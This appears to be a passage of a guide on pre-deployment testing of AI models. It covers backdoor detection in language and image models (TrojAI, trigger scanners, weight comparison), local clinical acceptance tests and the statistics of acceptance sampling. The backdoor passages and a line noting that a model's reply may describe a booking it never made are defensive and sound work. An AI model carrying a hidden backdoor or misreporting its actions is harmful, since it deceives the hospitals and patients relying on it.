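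Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the backdoor they designed to evade buyers with query access can survive further training, so a buyer cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor it has not found. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise an undiscovered backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much an attacker would alter an input. Alternatively, the supplier could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure, including the choice of random numbers. This would add considerable computation, and it suits a buyer who only rents computing power better than one who buys a finished model.

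### How well detectors work

The largest public effort to build backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights and is fast, but it becomes less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

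The evaluators scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. A perfect score in one test is a poor guide to the score in the next. In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams' best detectors scored 1.0. That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time when their trigger was present. The evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result fell to roughly 0.5. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

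Reese and colleagues also report that detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round. Many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can learn shortcuts that resemble triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Integrators may still want to know about these shortcuts, which could cause errors even without an attacker. The programme did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters (individual weights), and its report describes the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

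Newer scanners for open-weight language models are designed to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that prompts a model to reproduce text memorised in training, looks for fragments that recur, and tests which of them sharply change the model's behaviour. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 tries.

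The scanner mainly targets triggers that are fixed phrases. Its last step needs a way to measure the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures only for fixed sentences and insecure code. An integrator worried about something else, such as wrong drug doses, would have to design its own measure. When the researchers ran two older detectors on their own models, both found fewer backdoors than the original papers reported. Their scanner may also do worse on other people's models.

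*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not use the scanner's full method of extracting memorised text, so it shows only that random sampling is a weak way to find such a trigger.

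*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares weights instead of outputs. Its detector flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models in a test that included a different learning rate, the same kind of weakness that TrojAI had found. After the researchers rescaled the measurements, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. They made this correction after seeing the false alarms, so it needs testing on new models.

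Even a good scanner's results are easy to misread, because backdoored models are probably rare, though nobody knows how rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 downloadable language models have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. It will flag 88 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. Among the models that pass, 12 will have a backdoor, or about one in 7,900, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the suspected trigger rather than immediate rejection. A pass makes a backdoor about eight times less likely, but only for the kinds that the scanner can catch.

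The hospital can't use detectors that need the weights, because its model arrives sealed inside a product. It can ask the supplier which older model it started from and whether it scanned the weights itself. Reese and colleagues recommend combining such questions about origin with input filtering and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough. The hospital can also limit the harm a backdoor could do by having radiologists keep reading every scan.

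## Functional tests on the integrator's own data

Once the integrator knows which model it has, it can run the model on inputs with known correct answers. It should first run the supplier's reference set to check the installation, then a set of its own past cases to find out how well the model works on them. The integrator then breaks the results down by group, reviews the errors and stores everything for later comparison.

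### Guidance written for hospitals

Radiology departments have unusually specific guidance on these tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency's long manual for hospital physicists, *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), uses "acceptance" only for the test on the manufacturer's data and calls the test on the hospital's data "commissioning". Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, use "acceptance testing" for both. Their article is a commentary by 25 specialists, some of them FDA staff, and it introduces a task group of medical physicists that is preparing fuller recommendations.

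In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). In its announcement, the ACR (2026) listed steps for hospitals that include local acceptance testing before deployment, an inventory of AI tools, and rules for when to stop using one. SIIM (2026) describes the parameter as the first comprehensive "operating manual" for AI in clinical work.

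The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that local experts evaluate the model on local data, using performance measures that the practice has agreed beforehand and tailored to its patients and types of scan. The version on the College's website is a preview, so the approved wording may differ. It sets no minimum number of cases and no pass mark, and its preamble says that such documents are not inflexible rules. Stricter requirements may follow, as AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a trade-press report, says that the College's council was expected to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

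*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, similarly recommends that hospitals test even products with CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. It rates the evidence for this advice as moderate.

### Reproducing the supplier's result

The hospital installs the product in a test environment and runs the supplier's reference scans through it. Mahmood and colleagues want manufacturers to state the expected performance on these scans and how far a result may differ from it. If the result falls outside those limits, the hospital should find the cause with the supplier before testing anything else.

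If the supplier provides its results for each scan, the hospital should compare them scan by scan. If the supplier's installation flags 95 of the 200 scans in a reference set, the hospital's installation might also flag 95, but not the same ones, and comparing only the totals would miss the problem. The pattern of differences can suggest a cause. If all the scores are a little too low, the software may be reading the images with the wrong brightness range. If only the scans from one make of scanner differ, the fault may be in how the software reads that manufacturer's files.

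The reference scans should follow the same route as a patient's scan, from the image archive through the hospital's network to the radiologists' worklist. Loading them directly into the product tests the model but leaves most of the installation untested. The hospital should also send some files that the product ought to reject, such as a knee scan, because the hospital requires a visible message whenever the product can't process something.

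Some suppliers offer to tune the model on the hospital's data. The IAEA advises repeating the test on the manufacturer's data after tuning, and the results should stay broadly similar. A large change could mean that the hospital's data differ a lot from the data used to develop the original model. It might also mean that the regulator's approval no longer covers the product.

### Building the local test set

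The next test needs scans of the hospital's own patients. For a system meant to improve diagnosis, the IAEA suggests collecting past cases from a defined period, perhaps a year. The set should cover every scanner, protocol, patient group and clinical setting the hospital will use the model for, and include both easy and difficult cases. The hospital should draw the scans at random within each group, because radiologists choosing from memory would probably pick too many striking cases.

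The size of the test set varies between hospitals. One radiologist interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, recalled a review of "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before the system went live. The IAEA says that clear criteria for the size are hard to establish, but a hospital that has fixed its pass mark can calculate how many cases it needs. Suppose that the invented hospital's set has 1,000 scans from the past year, 300 of them with a haemorrhage.

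The people who label each scan shouldn't see the model's output, because it may influence their labels. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a hospital imaging platform that tested its AI products on 10,000 past cases. Two expert radiologists reviewed each case independently, and a third, more senior one settled their disagreements.

A cheaper method takes the labels from the radiologists' original reports. The American College of Radiology does this with a language model in its monitoring registry and calls the results "surrogate" labels. If the radiologist missed a small bleed that the model being tested flagged, the correct flag will count as a false alarm. If both missed it, the test won't reveal the error. Another shortcut is to have experts review only the scans on which the model and the report disagree, which corrects the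 first kind of error but not the second.

**Test data should not overlap with training data.** Mahmood and colleagues describe a tool that the Argentine province of Salta deployed in 2017 to identify adolescents at high risk of pregnancy. Independent auditors found that its accuracy was inflated because its developers had trained and tested it on nearly identical data.

The IAEA rules out any scan that the hospital used for tuning or for the earlier installation test. It also rules out other scans from the same patients, because two scans of the same head have a lot in common. The hospital can avoid most overlap with the supplier's training data by using scans made after the supplier finished training. If the hospital has too few cases, the IAEA suggests asking similar hospitals for theirs or looking for a public data set that matches the local setting. Public scans are riskier because the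 supplier may well have trained on them.

Only 5% of the hospital's scans show a haemorrhage, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. The hospital therefore enriches the test set by including a larger share of haemorrhages than it sees in practice.

Enrichment is safe for measuring sensitivity and specificity if the hospital samples each group at random. The 300 haemorrhages should be drawn from all those in the past year, including the faint ones, and the 700 other scans from all the rest, including those with tumours or calcium deposits that can look like blood. To avoid labelling all 20,000 scans, the hospital can use the original reports to sort them into two groups, sample from each group and have experts label only the sampled scans.

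### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Enrichment does distort the share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. This depends on prevalence, the share of scans that show a haemorrhage:

share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that the model performs exactly as the supplier claims, with 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity:

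| | Local test set | One year at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Scans with a haemorrhage | 300 (30%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Correct alarms | 285 | 950 |
| False alarms | 42 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 285 ÷ 327 = 87% | 950 ÷ 2,090 = 45% |

The model is equally good in both columns. In practice there are 19 scans without a haemorrhage for every scan with one, so a 6% error rate on the scans without one produces more false alarms than true ones. If the hospital told its radiologists that 87% of alarms were correct, they would soon find that fewer than half were, and might stop opening flagged scans promptly.

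*ESR Essentials* distinguishes measures of how well a model tells two conditions apart, such as sensitivity, from measures of how far to trust a particular result, such as positive predictive value. It recommends reporting both and asking clinicians to estimate the local prevalence. The American College of Radiology's online catalogue of AI products now includes a calculator that predicts how a product will perform at a hospital's own prevalence.

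The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the prevalence changes, but they may not. A hospital that treats more haemorrhages may also treat larger ones, if ambulances bring it the worst injuries, and larger haemorrhages are probably easier to find. So the supplier's sensitivity figure may be wrong for that hospital even after it corrects for prevalence.

### Results by subgroup and equipment

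Suppose that the model flags 279 of the 300 haemorrhages in the local set. Its sensitivity is 93%, above the 90% that the hospital requires. The hospital then sorts the same results by scanner:

| Scanner | Haemorrhages | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| B | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| C | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| All | 300 | 279 | 93% |

The model misses 11 haemorrhages on scanner C, but would miss only 2 at the error rate of the other two scanners. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but scanner C may not be the cause. If it stands beside the ward for patients with milder symptoms, the haemorrhages it scans may be smaller and harder to detect on any scanner. The hospital can check by comparing haemorrhages of similar size across the three scanners. If the gap remains, the hospital should look at scanner C's settings, and could exclude that scanner from the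 operating domain until the supplier fixes the problem.

The hospital should do the same for age, sex, type of haemorrhage and the department that ordered the scan. Mahmood and colleagues add rare cases and images with known artefacts, and want enough labelled cases for every subgroup in the local population. Few hospitals will have that many for small subgroups. If the hospital tests twenty subgroups, a few will also look bad by chance. It should therefore decide before testing which subgroups have their own pass mark, and treat poor results in the others as a reason to collect more cases.

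### Reviewing the errors

A radiologist should then look at every missed haemorrhage and a good sample of the false alarms. Mahmood and colleagues recommend this kind of review alongside the overall figures. The model passed with 21 misses, which might be tolerable if the haemorrhages were all tiny but would be alarming if several were large.

The reviewer notes the likely cause of each error, such as a patient who moved, an old surgical scar or a mistake in the label. If the label was wrong, the hospital should correct it, but it should check the labels on scans that the model got right just as carefully. Otherwise every correction will raise the model's score.

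Some of the correct flags are also worth checking if the product marks the suspicious area, because the model may have flagged a calcium deposit in a scan that happened to have a haemorrhage elsewhere. That counts as a success in the table, but the model would probably miss the same haemorrhage in a patient without the deposit.

After seeing the errors, the hospital may want a different alarm threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the threshold locally when necessary. A lower threshold catches more haemorrhages but raises more false alarms. If the hospital picks the threshold that works best on its 1,000 scans, the results on those scans will slightly overstate how well the threshold works, because part of the improvement comes from quirks of that sample. The hospital therefore needs other scans to test the new threshold.

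### Two local tests of commercial products

In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021) describe a test much like the invented hospital's. They ran Aidoc's haemorrhage detector, which already had FDA clearance, on 3,605 emergency head CT scans of adults at their own institution. Of these, 349 (9.7%) showed a haemorrhage.

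The product had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 97.7%, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. At the invented hospital's prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 68% of alarms correct. Accuracy varied with the patient's age and sex, with earlier brain surgery, and with the type and number of haemorrhages. Mahmood and colleagues point out that some of the errors had no apparent cause. A hospital can't write an exclusion for those errors, as it can for patients who have had brain surgery.

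The second test had a much worse result. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it with little independent evidence of its accuracy. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

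At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709.
- Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.
- The cases it caught included just 183 patients to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in good time, and these were the patients whom an alert could have helped most.

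Low prevalence explains some of the false alarms but not the missed cases. Wong and colleagues also calculated the ranking measure that TrojAI used for backdoor detectors, which does not depend on prevalence. The model scored 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, while Epic's documents reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis and its onset, which doctors dispute. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital first. That may be true, but then a hospital could not rely on the model as delivered.

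Epic has since changed the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and had reduced the model's reliance on orders for antibiotics. A model that uses such orders can appear to predict sepsis that a doctor already suspects. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The figures from Michigan therefore do not describe the current version. Each hospital that follows Epic's advice ends up with a slightly different model, so one hospital's test is weaker evidence for the next. Each hospital must also set aside some patients' data for testing and leave it out of training.

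Both studies come from single institutions, and other hospitals might get better or worse results. Still, they suggest that regulatory clearance and wide adoption are poor substitutes for a local test. The haemorrhage detector would narrowly pass the invented hospital's requirement of 90% sensitivity. The original sepsis model would fail almost any reasonable requirement, and a few hundred labelled cases would have been enough to show this.

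### Recording a baseline

The hospital should keep the labelled scans, the model's score and flag for each one, the results for every subgroup, and the model's exact version and alarm threshold. The IAEA treats these results as the baseline for routine tests after the model goes into use. Without the individual scores, the hospital could tell later that sensitivity had fallen from 93% to 90%, but not which scans the model had scored differently.

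In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues tested software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, when it was first installed and after upgrades. They recommend that institutions keep their own benchmark data for such tests. Mahmood and colleagues also suggest recording the initial opinions of clinicians who tried the product. These records make it easier to judge later complaints that the product has become slower or less helpful.

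All of these tests use past cases, so the hospital can't learn from them how quickly flags arrive on a busy night or how radiologists respond to them. A silent run on live scans should therefore follow.

### Extra steps for language models

Functional tests are more complicated for a language model because its output can vary randomly and an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways. Suppose the hospital also considers buying a language model that reads radiology reports and passes a list of follow-up appointments to the booking software. The hospital would test it in the same way as the haemorrhage model, with some additions.

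**Repeated runs.** The hospital runs each of 200 past reports through the model five times, with the instructions and settings it will use in practice. Suppose the model gets 170 reports right every time, 20 right three times out of five, and 10 wrong every time. Its average accuracy is (170 × 5 + 20 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 91%, but it is reliable on only 85% of the reports. The average predicts how many lists will be correct if the model reads each report once. The 85% figure is more useful for finding problems, because a single run would have produced correct lists for most of the 20 unreliable reports.

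The 1,000 outputs come from only 200 reports, so they do not amount to 1,000 test cases. Further runs would add no information about other kinds of report. Turning off random sampling reduces the variation between runs, though a hosted service may still give slightly different answers.

**Output format and tool calls.** The booking software can only read the list if the list has the right structure. A simple program can check every output for missing fields, impossible dates and departments that do not exist. The hospital should count a list the software cannot read as an error, even if a person could have understood it.

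If the model makes bookings itself through tool calls, the hospital should run these tests on a copy of the booking system and check that the model chose the right tool, entered the right patient and date, and made no booking when the report did not require one. The hospital should check the final state of the system as well as the model's written reply, because the reply may describe a booking that the model never made.

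**Validating an automatic grader.** Checking 1,000 free-text answers by hand takes a long time, so integrators often use a second language model to grade them. The hospital must test this grader too. Suppose radiologists grade 200 answers without seeing its output, and find 180 acceptable and 20 wrong. The grader passes 176 of the acceptable answers, but also 12 of the wrong ones.

The grader's verdicts match the radiologists' on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%, but a grader that passed every answer would match on 90%. This grader misses 60% of the wrong answers, which it is mainly meant to catch. The hospital should therefore report separately how often the grader passes acceptable answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

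It can also use those two rates to correct the grader's results. If the grader passes 92% of a larger set of answers, and p is the share that is really acceptable, then:

0.978 × p + 0.60 × (1 − p) = 0.92, so p ≈ 0.85

The real figure is therefore closer to 85% than to 92%. The correction is rough because the 60% comes from only 20 wrong answers. The hospital could make it more precise by having radiologists grade more answers, especially from the kinds of report where the model often fails. It should also keep the grader's version and instructions the same, since a change to either could raise the model's score even if its answers were no better.

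## How many test cases are needed, and what a pass then shows

In the local test, the invented hospital's model flagged 279 of 300 haemorrhages, or 93%, above the 90% the hospital requires. But a model whose true sensitivity is below 90% can also score 93% if the sample happens to contain many easy cases. The hospital needs to know how likely that is, and it can calculate this using a method for judging batches of manufactured goods.

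### Sampling plans and their two risks

According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used acceptance sampling to test bullets in the Second World War, and the statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig made it popular. Testing a bullet destroys it, so Dodge proposed judging each lot by a random sample.

A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defective items the buyer will tolerate in the sample. For the hospital, the lot is all the haemorrhages its scanners will record while it uses the model, and a defective item is a haemorrhage the model misses.

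If the model misses a share p of all haemorrhages, and the cases are independent, the probability that it passes is:

P(pass) = sum, for k from 0 to c, of [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Plotting this probability against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The curve falls gradually instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at the required limit, so the plan can make two kinds of mistake. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a model that is worse than required, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that is as good as claimed. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan can protect both the customer and the supplier, but better protection for both requires a larger sample.

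### Tests that allow no misses

The smallest test is one in which the model must find every haemorrhage. It finds one with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the hospital wants confidence C that a model missing a share p would fail, it needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With a tolerated miss rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the number of haemorrhage cases in the test, n, must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.90) = 28.4, so the hospital needs 29.

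A quick approximation for n is 3 ÷ p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and here it gives 30 cases. After 300 cases without a failure, the same rule lets a tester be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 300, or 1%.

However, even if the supplier's claim of 95% sensitivity is true, the hospital would probably reject the model under this test. Its chance of finding all 29 haemorrhages is 0.95²⁹, or 23%, so the supplier would have good reason to refuse the contract.

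### Allowing some misses

To reject fewer good models at the same consumer's risk, the hospital must test more cases and allow some misses. With 180 haemorrhages and up to 11 misses allowed, the exact formula gives a 4.6% chance of passing for a model with 90% sensitivity and 80.8% for one with 95%. Allowing a twelfth miss would raise the 90% model's chance to 8.0%. The plan uses one case more than the minimum needed to keep the consumer's risk under 5% and pass a model with the claimed 95% sensitivity at least 80% of the time.

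The hospital's 300 archived haemorrhages permit a stricter plan, with up to 21 misses:

| True sensitivity | Chance of passing: 29 cases, no misses | 180 cases, up to 11 misses | 300 cases, up to 21 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 93% | 12% | 39% | 56% |
| 95% | 23% | 81% | 95% |
| 98% | 56% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The model missed 21 of the 300, the most the third plan allows, so it would pass. With one more miss, it would still have scored above 92%, but the hospital could no longer have been 95% confident that the true figure was at least 90%.

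Collecting enough cases can take a long time. Only 5% of the hospital's scans show a haemorrhage, so finding 180 cases requires about 3,600 consecutive scans, which take a little over nine weeks. The hospital can avoid the wait by using archived scans. But it may have to wait nine weeks if it needs scans made after the supplier finished training, or a fresh set because the supplier has seen the old one.

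Separate requirements for subgroups make this worse. Scanner C contributed 50 haemorrhages to the local set, so a plan for that scanner can allow only one miss if the consumer's risk is to stay below 5%. A model with 95% sensitivity would pass that plan 28% of the time. A hospital that wants the same assurance for each of its three scanners needs roughly three times as many cases.

### What a pass says about the model

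A pass at 95% confidence means that a model with 90% sensitivity would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, the hospital would have to know how common good models are.

Suppose that half the haemorrhage models on the market have 95% sensitivity and the other half have 90%. The better models will make up 83% of those that pass the 29-case test (0.226 ÷ (0.226 + 0.047)) and 95% of those that pass the 180-case test. Both tests have almost the same consumer's risk, but passing the larger one is much better evidence because the better models pass it far more often than they pass the smaller one.

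Models that only just meet the requirement are also likely to fail the test. A model with 93% sensitivity is acceptable, but under the 180-case plan it fails 61% of the time. A model may therefore fail because the sample was too small to show that it is adequate.

NIST notes that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a lot is acceptable, rather than to estimate its quality. The hospital also needs an estimate, because it has to plan for the cases the model will miss each year. It should therefore report the measured sensitivity and its margin of error along with the pass or fail result.

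### What can spoil the calculation

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, the labels are correct, the sample resembles future use, and a single model is tested once. Real acceptance tests often break these assumptions, and most of the common violations make the consumer's risk higher than calculated.

**Related cases.** If the model misses a haemorrhage on one scan, it will probably miss it on other scans of the same patient. Suppose the 180 haemorrhage scans come from 60 patients with three scans each, and the correlation between results for the same patient is 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so the scans provide only as much information as about 90 independent cases. The simplest remedy is to use one scan per patient.

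**Test cases that do not follow the operational profile.** *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. The model described earlier misses half the haemorrhages of one hard-to-see type. That type makes up a fifth of all haemorrhages, so the model's true sensitivity is 90%. But if the type makes up only a tenth of the test cases, the model's expected sensitivity in the test is 95%, and it will pass the 180-case plan 81% of the time. Testing more cases from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

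Wrong labels in the test data can lower the number of misses a model is allowed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The engineers want 99.99% confidence that the model misses at most 0.2% of them. On 100,000 test images, each with a stop sign, the model passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a dangerous miss, the limit drops to 64.

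If 2% of the hospital's labels might be hiding misses, the hospital must show that the measured miss rate is below 8% rather than 10%, so its 180-case plan can allow only 8 misses instead of 11. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass less than half the time, even if all the labels were correct. Improving the labels may therefore reduce the supplier's risk more cheaply than adding scans.

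**Inputs outside the operating domain.** Tests on in-domain scans don't measure how the model performs on other scans. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the model fails on every such input. In their example, they estimate that 0.05% of inputs will fall outside the domain, so the tests must show a failure rate of about 0.15% within the domain instead of 0.2%. The 0.05% estimate comes partly from expert judgement, and testing cannot remove its uncertainty.

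**Repeated looks.** Suppose the hospital plans to accept the model if it misses none of the first 29 haemorrhages, at most one of the first 46, or at most two of the first 61. Each rule alone has a consumer's risk just under 5%, but together they have a risk of 9%, because a weak model gets three chances to pass by luck. Retesting also raises the risk. If the supplier resubmits an unchanged model with 90% sensitivity for a second 180-case test, its chance of passing at least once rises from 4.6% to about 9%, even if all the scans are new.

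**Choosing the best of several suppliers.** If five suppliers each offer a model with 90% sensitivity, the chance that at least one passes the 180-case plan is about 21%. The winner's measured score will also tend to be too high, because the hospital picked it for a high score that was partly luck. The hospital can avoid both problems by comparing the models on one set of scans and then running the acceptance test on the winner alone, with a second set.

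### Stopping a test early

An integrator can look at the results as they arrive if the test plan accounts for every look. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each case, the tester updates a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far.

For the hospital, the hypotheses are that the model misses 10% of haemorrhages and that it misses 5%. With a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 20%, the test runs as follows:

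1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. For each missed haemorrhage, multiply the ratio by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2.
3. For each haemorrhage found, multiply it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947.
4. Accept the model when the ratio falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625 or lower.
5. Reject it when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 or higher.

A model that misses nothing passes after 52 haemorrhages. Each miss takes about 13 further detections to offset, and a model that misses the first three haemorrhages is rejected immediately. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 114 cases if the true sensitivity is 95% and about 65 if it is 90%, compared with 180 for the fixed plan.

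An individual test can still run past 180 cases, so the hospital should set a maximum in advance and decide what happens if the test reaches it. The order of the cases must also be fair, because if the archive lists the large, obvious haemorrhages first, the model could pass before being tested on a difficult one. A test that stops after 52 cases leaves very few for checking each scanner, so the hospital might prefer to finish the full sample even when the overall result is clear. A sequential test is probably most useful for rejecting poor models quickly.

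### Error bars for language models

Published test scores for language models often come without a margin of error. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that these evaluations are experiments and need the same statistics as any other. It recommends reporting each score's standard error (the typical size of its chance error), using clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, and calculating beforehand whether the test is large enough for its purpose.

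Clustering matters for the hospital's other candidate, the language model that extracts follow-up appointments from radiology reports. It averaged 91% accuracy over five runs on each of 200 reports.

If the hospital treats the 1,000 outputs as independent, the standard error of the 91% score is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 89.2% to 92.8%. But the outputs come from only 200 independent reports, each run five times. If the hospital averages the five runs for each report and calculates the standard error from those 200 averages, it gets 1.7 points and an interval of about 87.7% to 94.3%. If the requirement is 88%, the model would appear to pass clearly under the first calculation, but the second shows that the evidence falls just short.

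The gap can be larger. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the real ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It also cites a method by Feng and colleagues that accounts for an AI grader's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. The hospital's correction for its grader is based on only 20 wrong answers, which adds uncertainty that neither margin above includes.

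NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margin for benchmark accuracy on the hospital's 200 reports is about 1 point either way, because the only uncertainty is how the model's answers vary between runs. To estimate generalized accuracy on future reports, the hospital needs the wider margin of about 3 points, because another 200 reports might be harder or easier.

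NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. It can give narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but requires more assumptions about the data. An integrator with 200 reports and one candidate can do without it, because the average for each report and its standard error will usually be enough for a yes-or-no acceptance decision.

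### Very rare failures

All the examples so far tolerate failure rates of several percent. Much lower rates require far more cases. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need 29,956 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), from the zero-failure formula). If the plan allows one failure, they need about 47,400 trials.

How long the hospital must test depends on the kind of failure. Suppose it wants to show that the product fails to display an error message on fewer than 1 in 10,000 scans. Every scan counts as a trial, so the test takes about 18 months of normal work, or less if the hospital replays archived scans. But to show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 haemorrhages, the hospital would need thirty years of its haemorrhage cases, and the model would have to miss none of them.

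Safety engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even a test that ends at the first failure would be expected to last 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. Butler and Finelli then examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests.

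Engineers could fix each bug as it appears and project the trend of improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs, assuming the trend would continue indefinitely. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug appears less often than the one before.

They could also have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence at the required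 level. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, even though the system may be hundreds of times less reliable than the calculation suggests.

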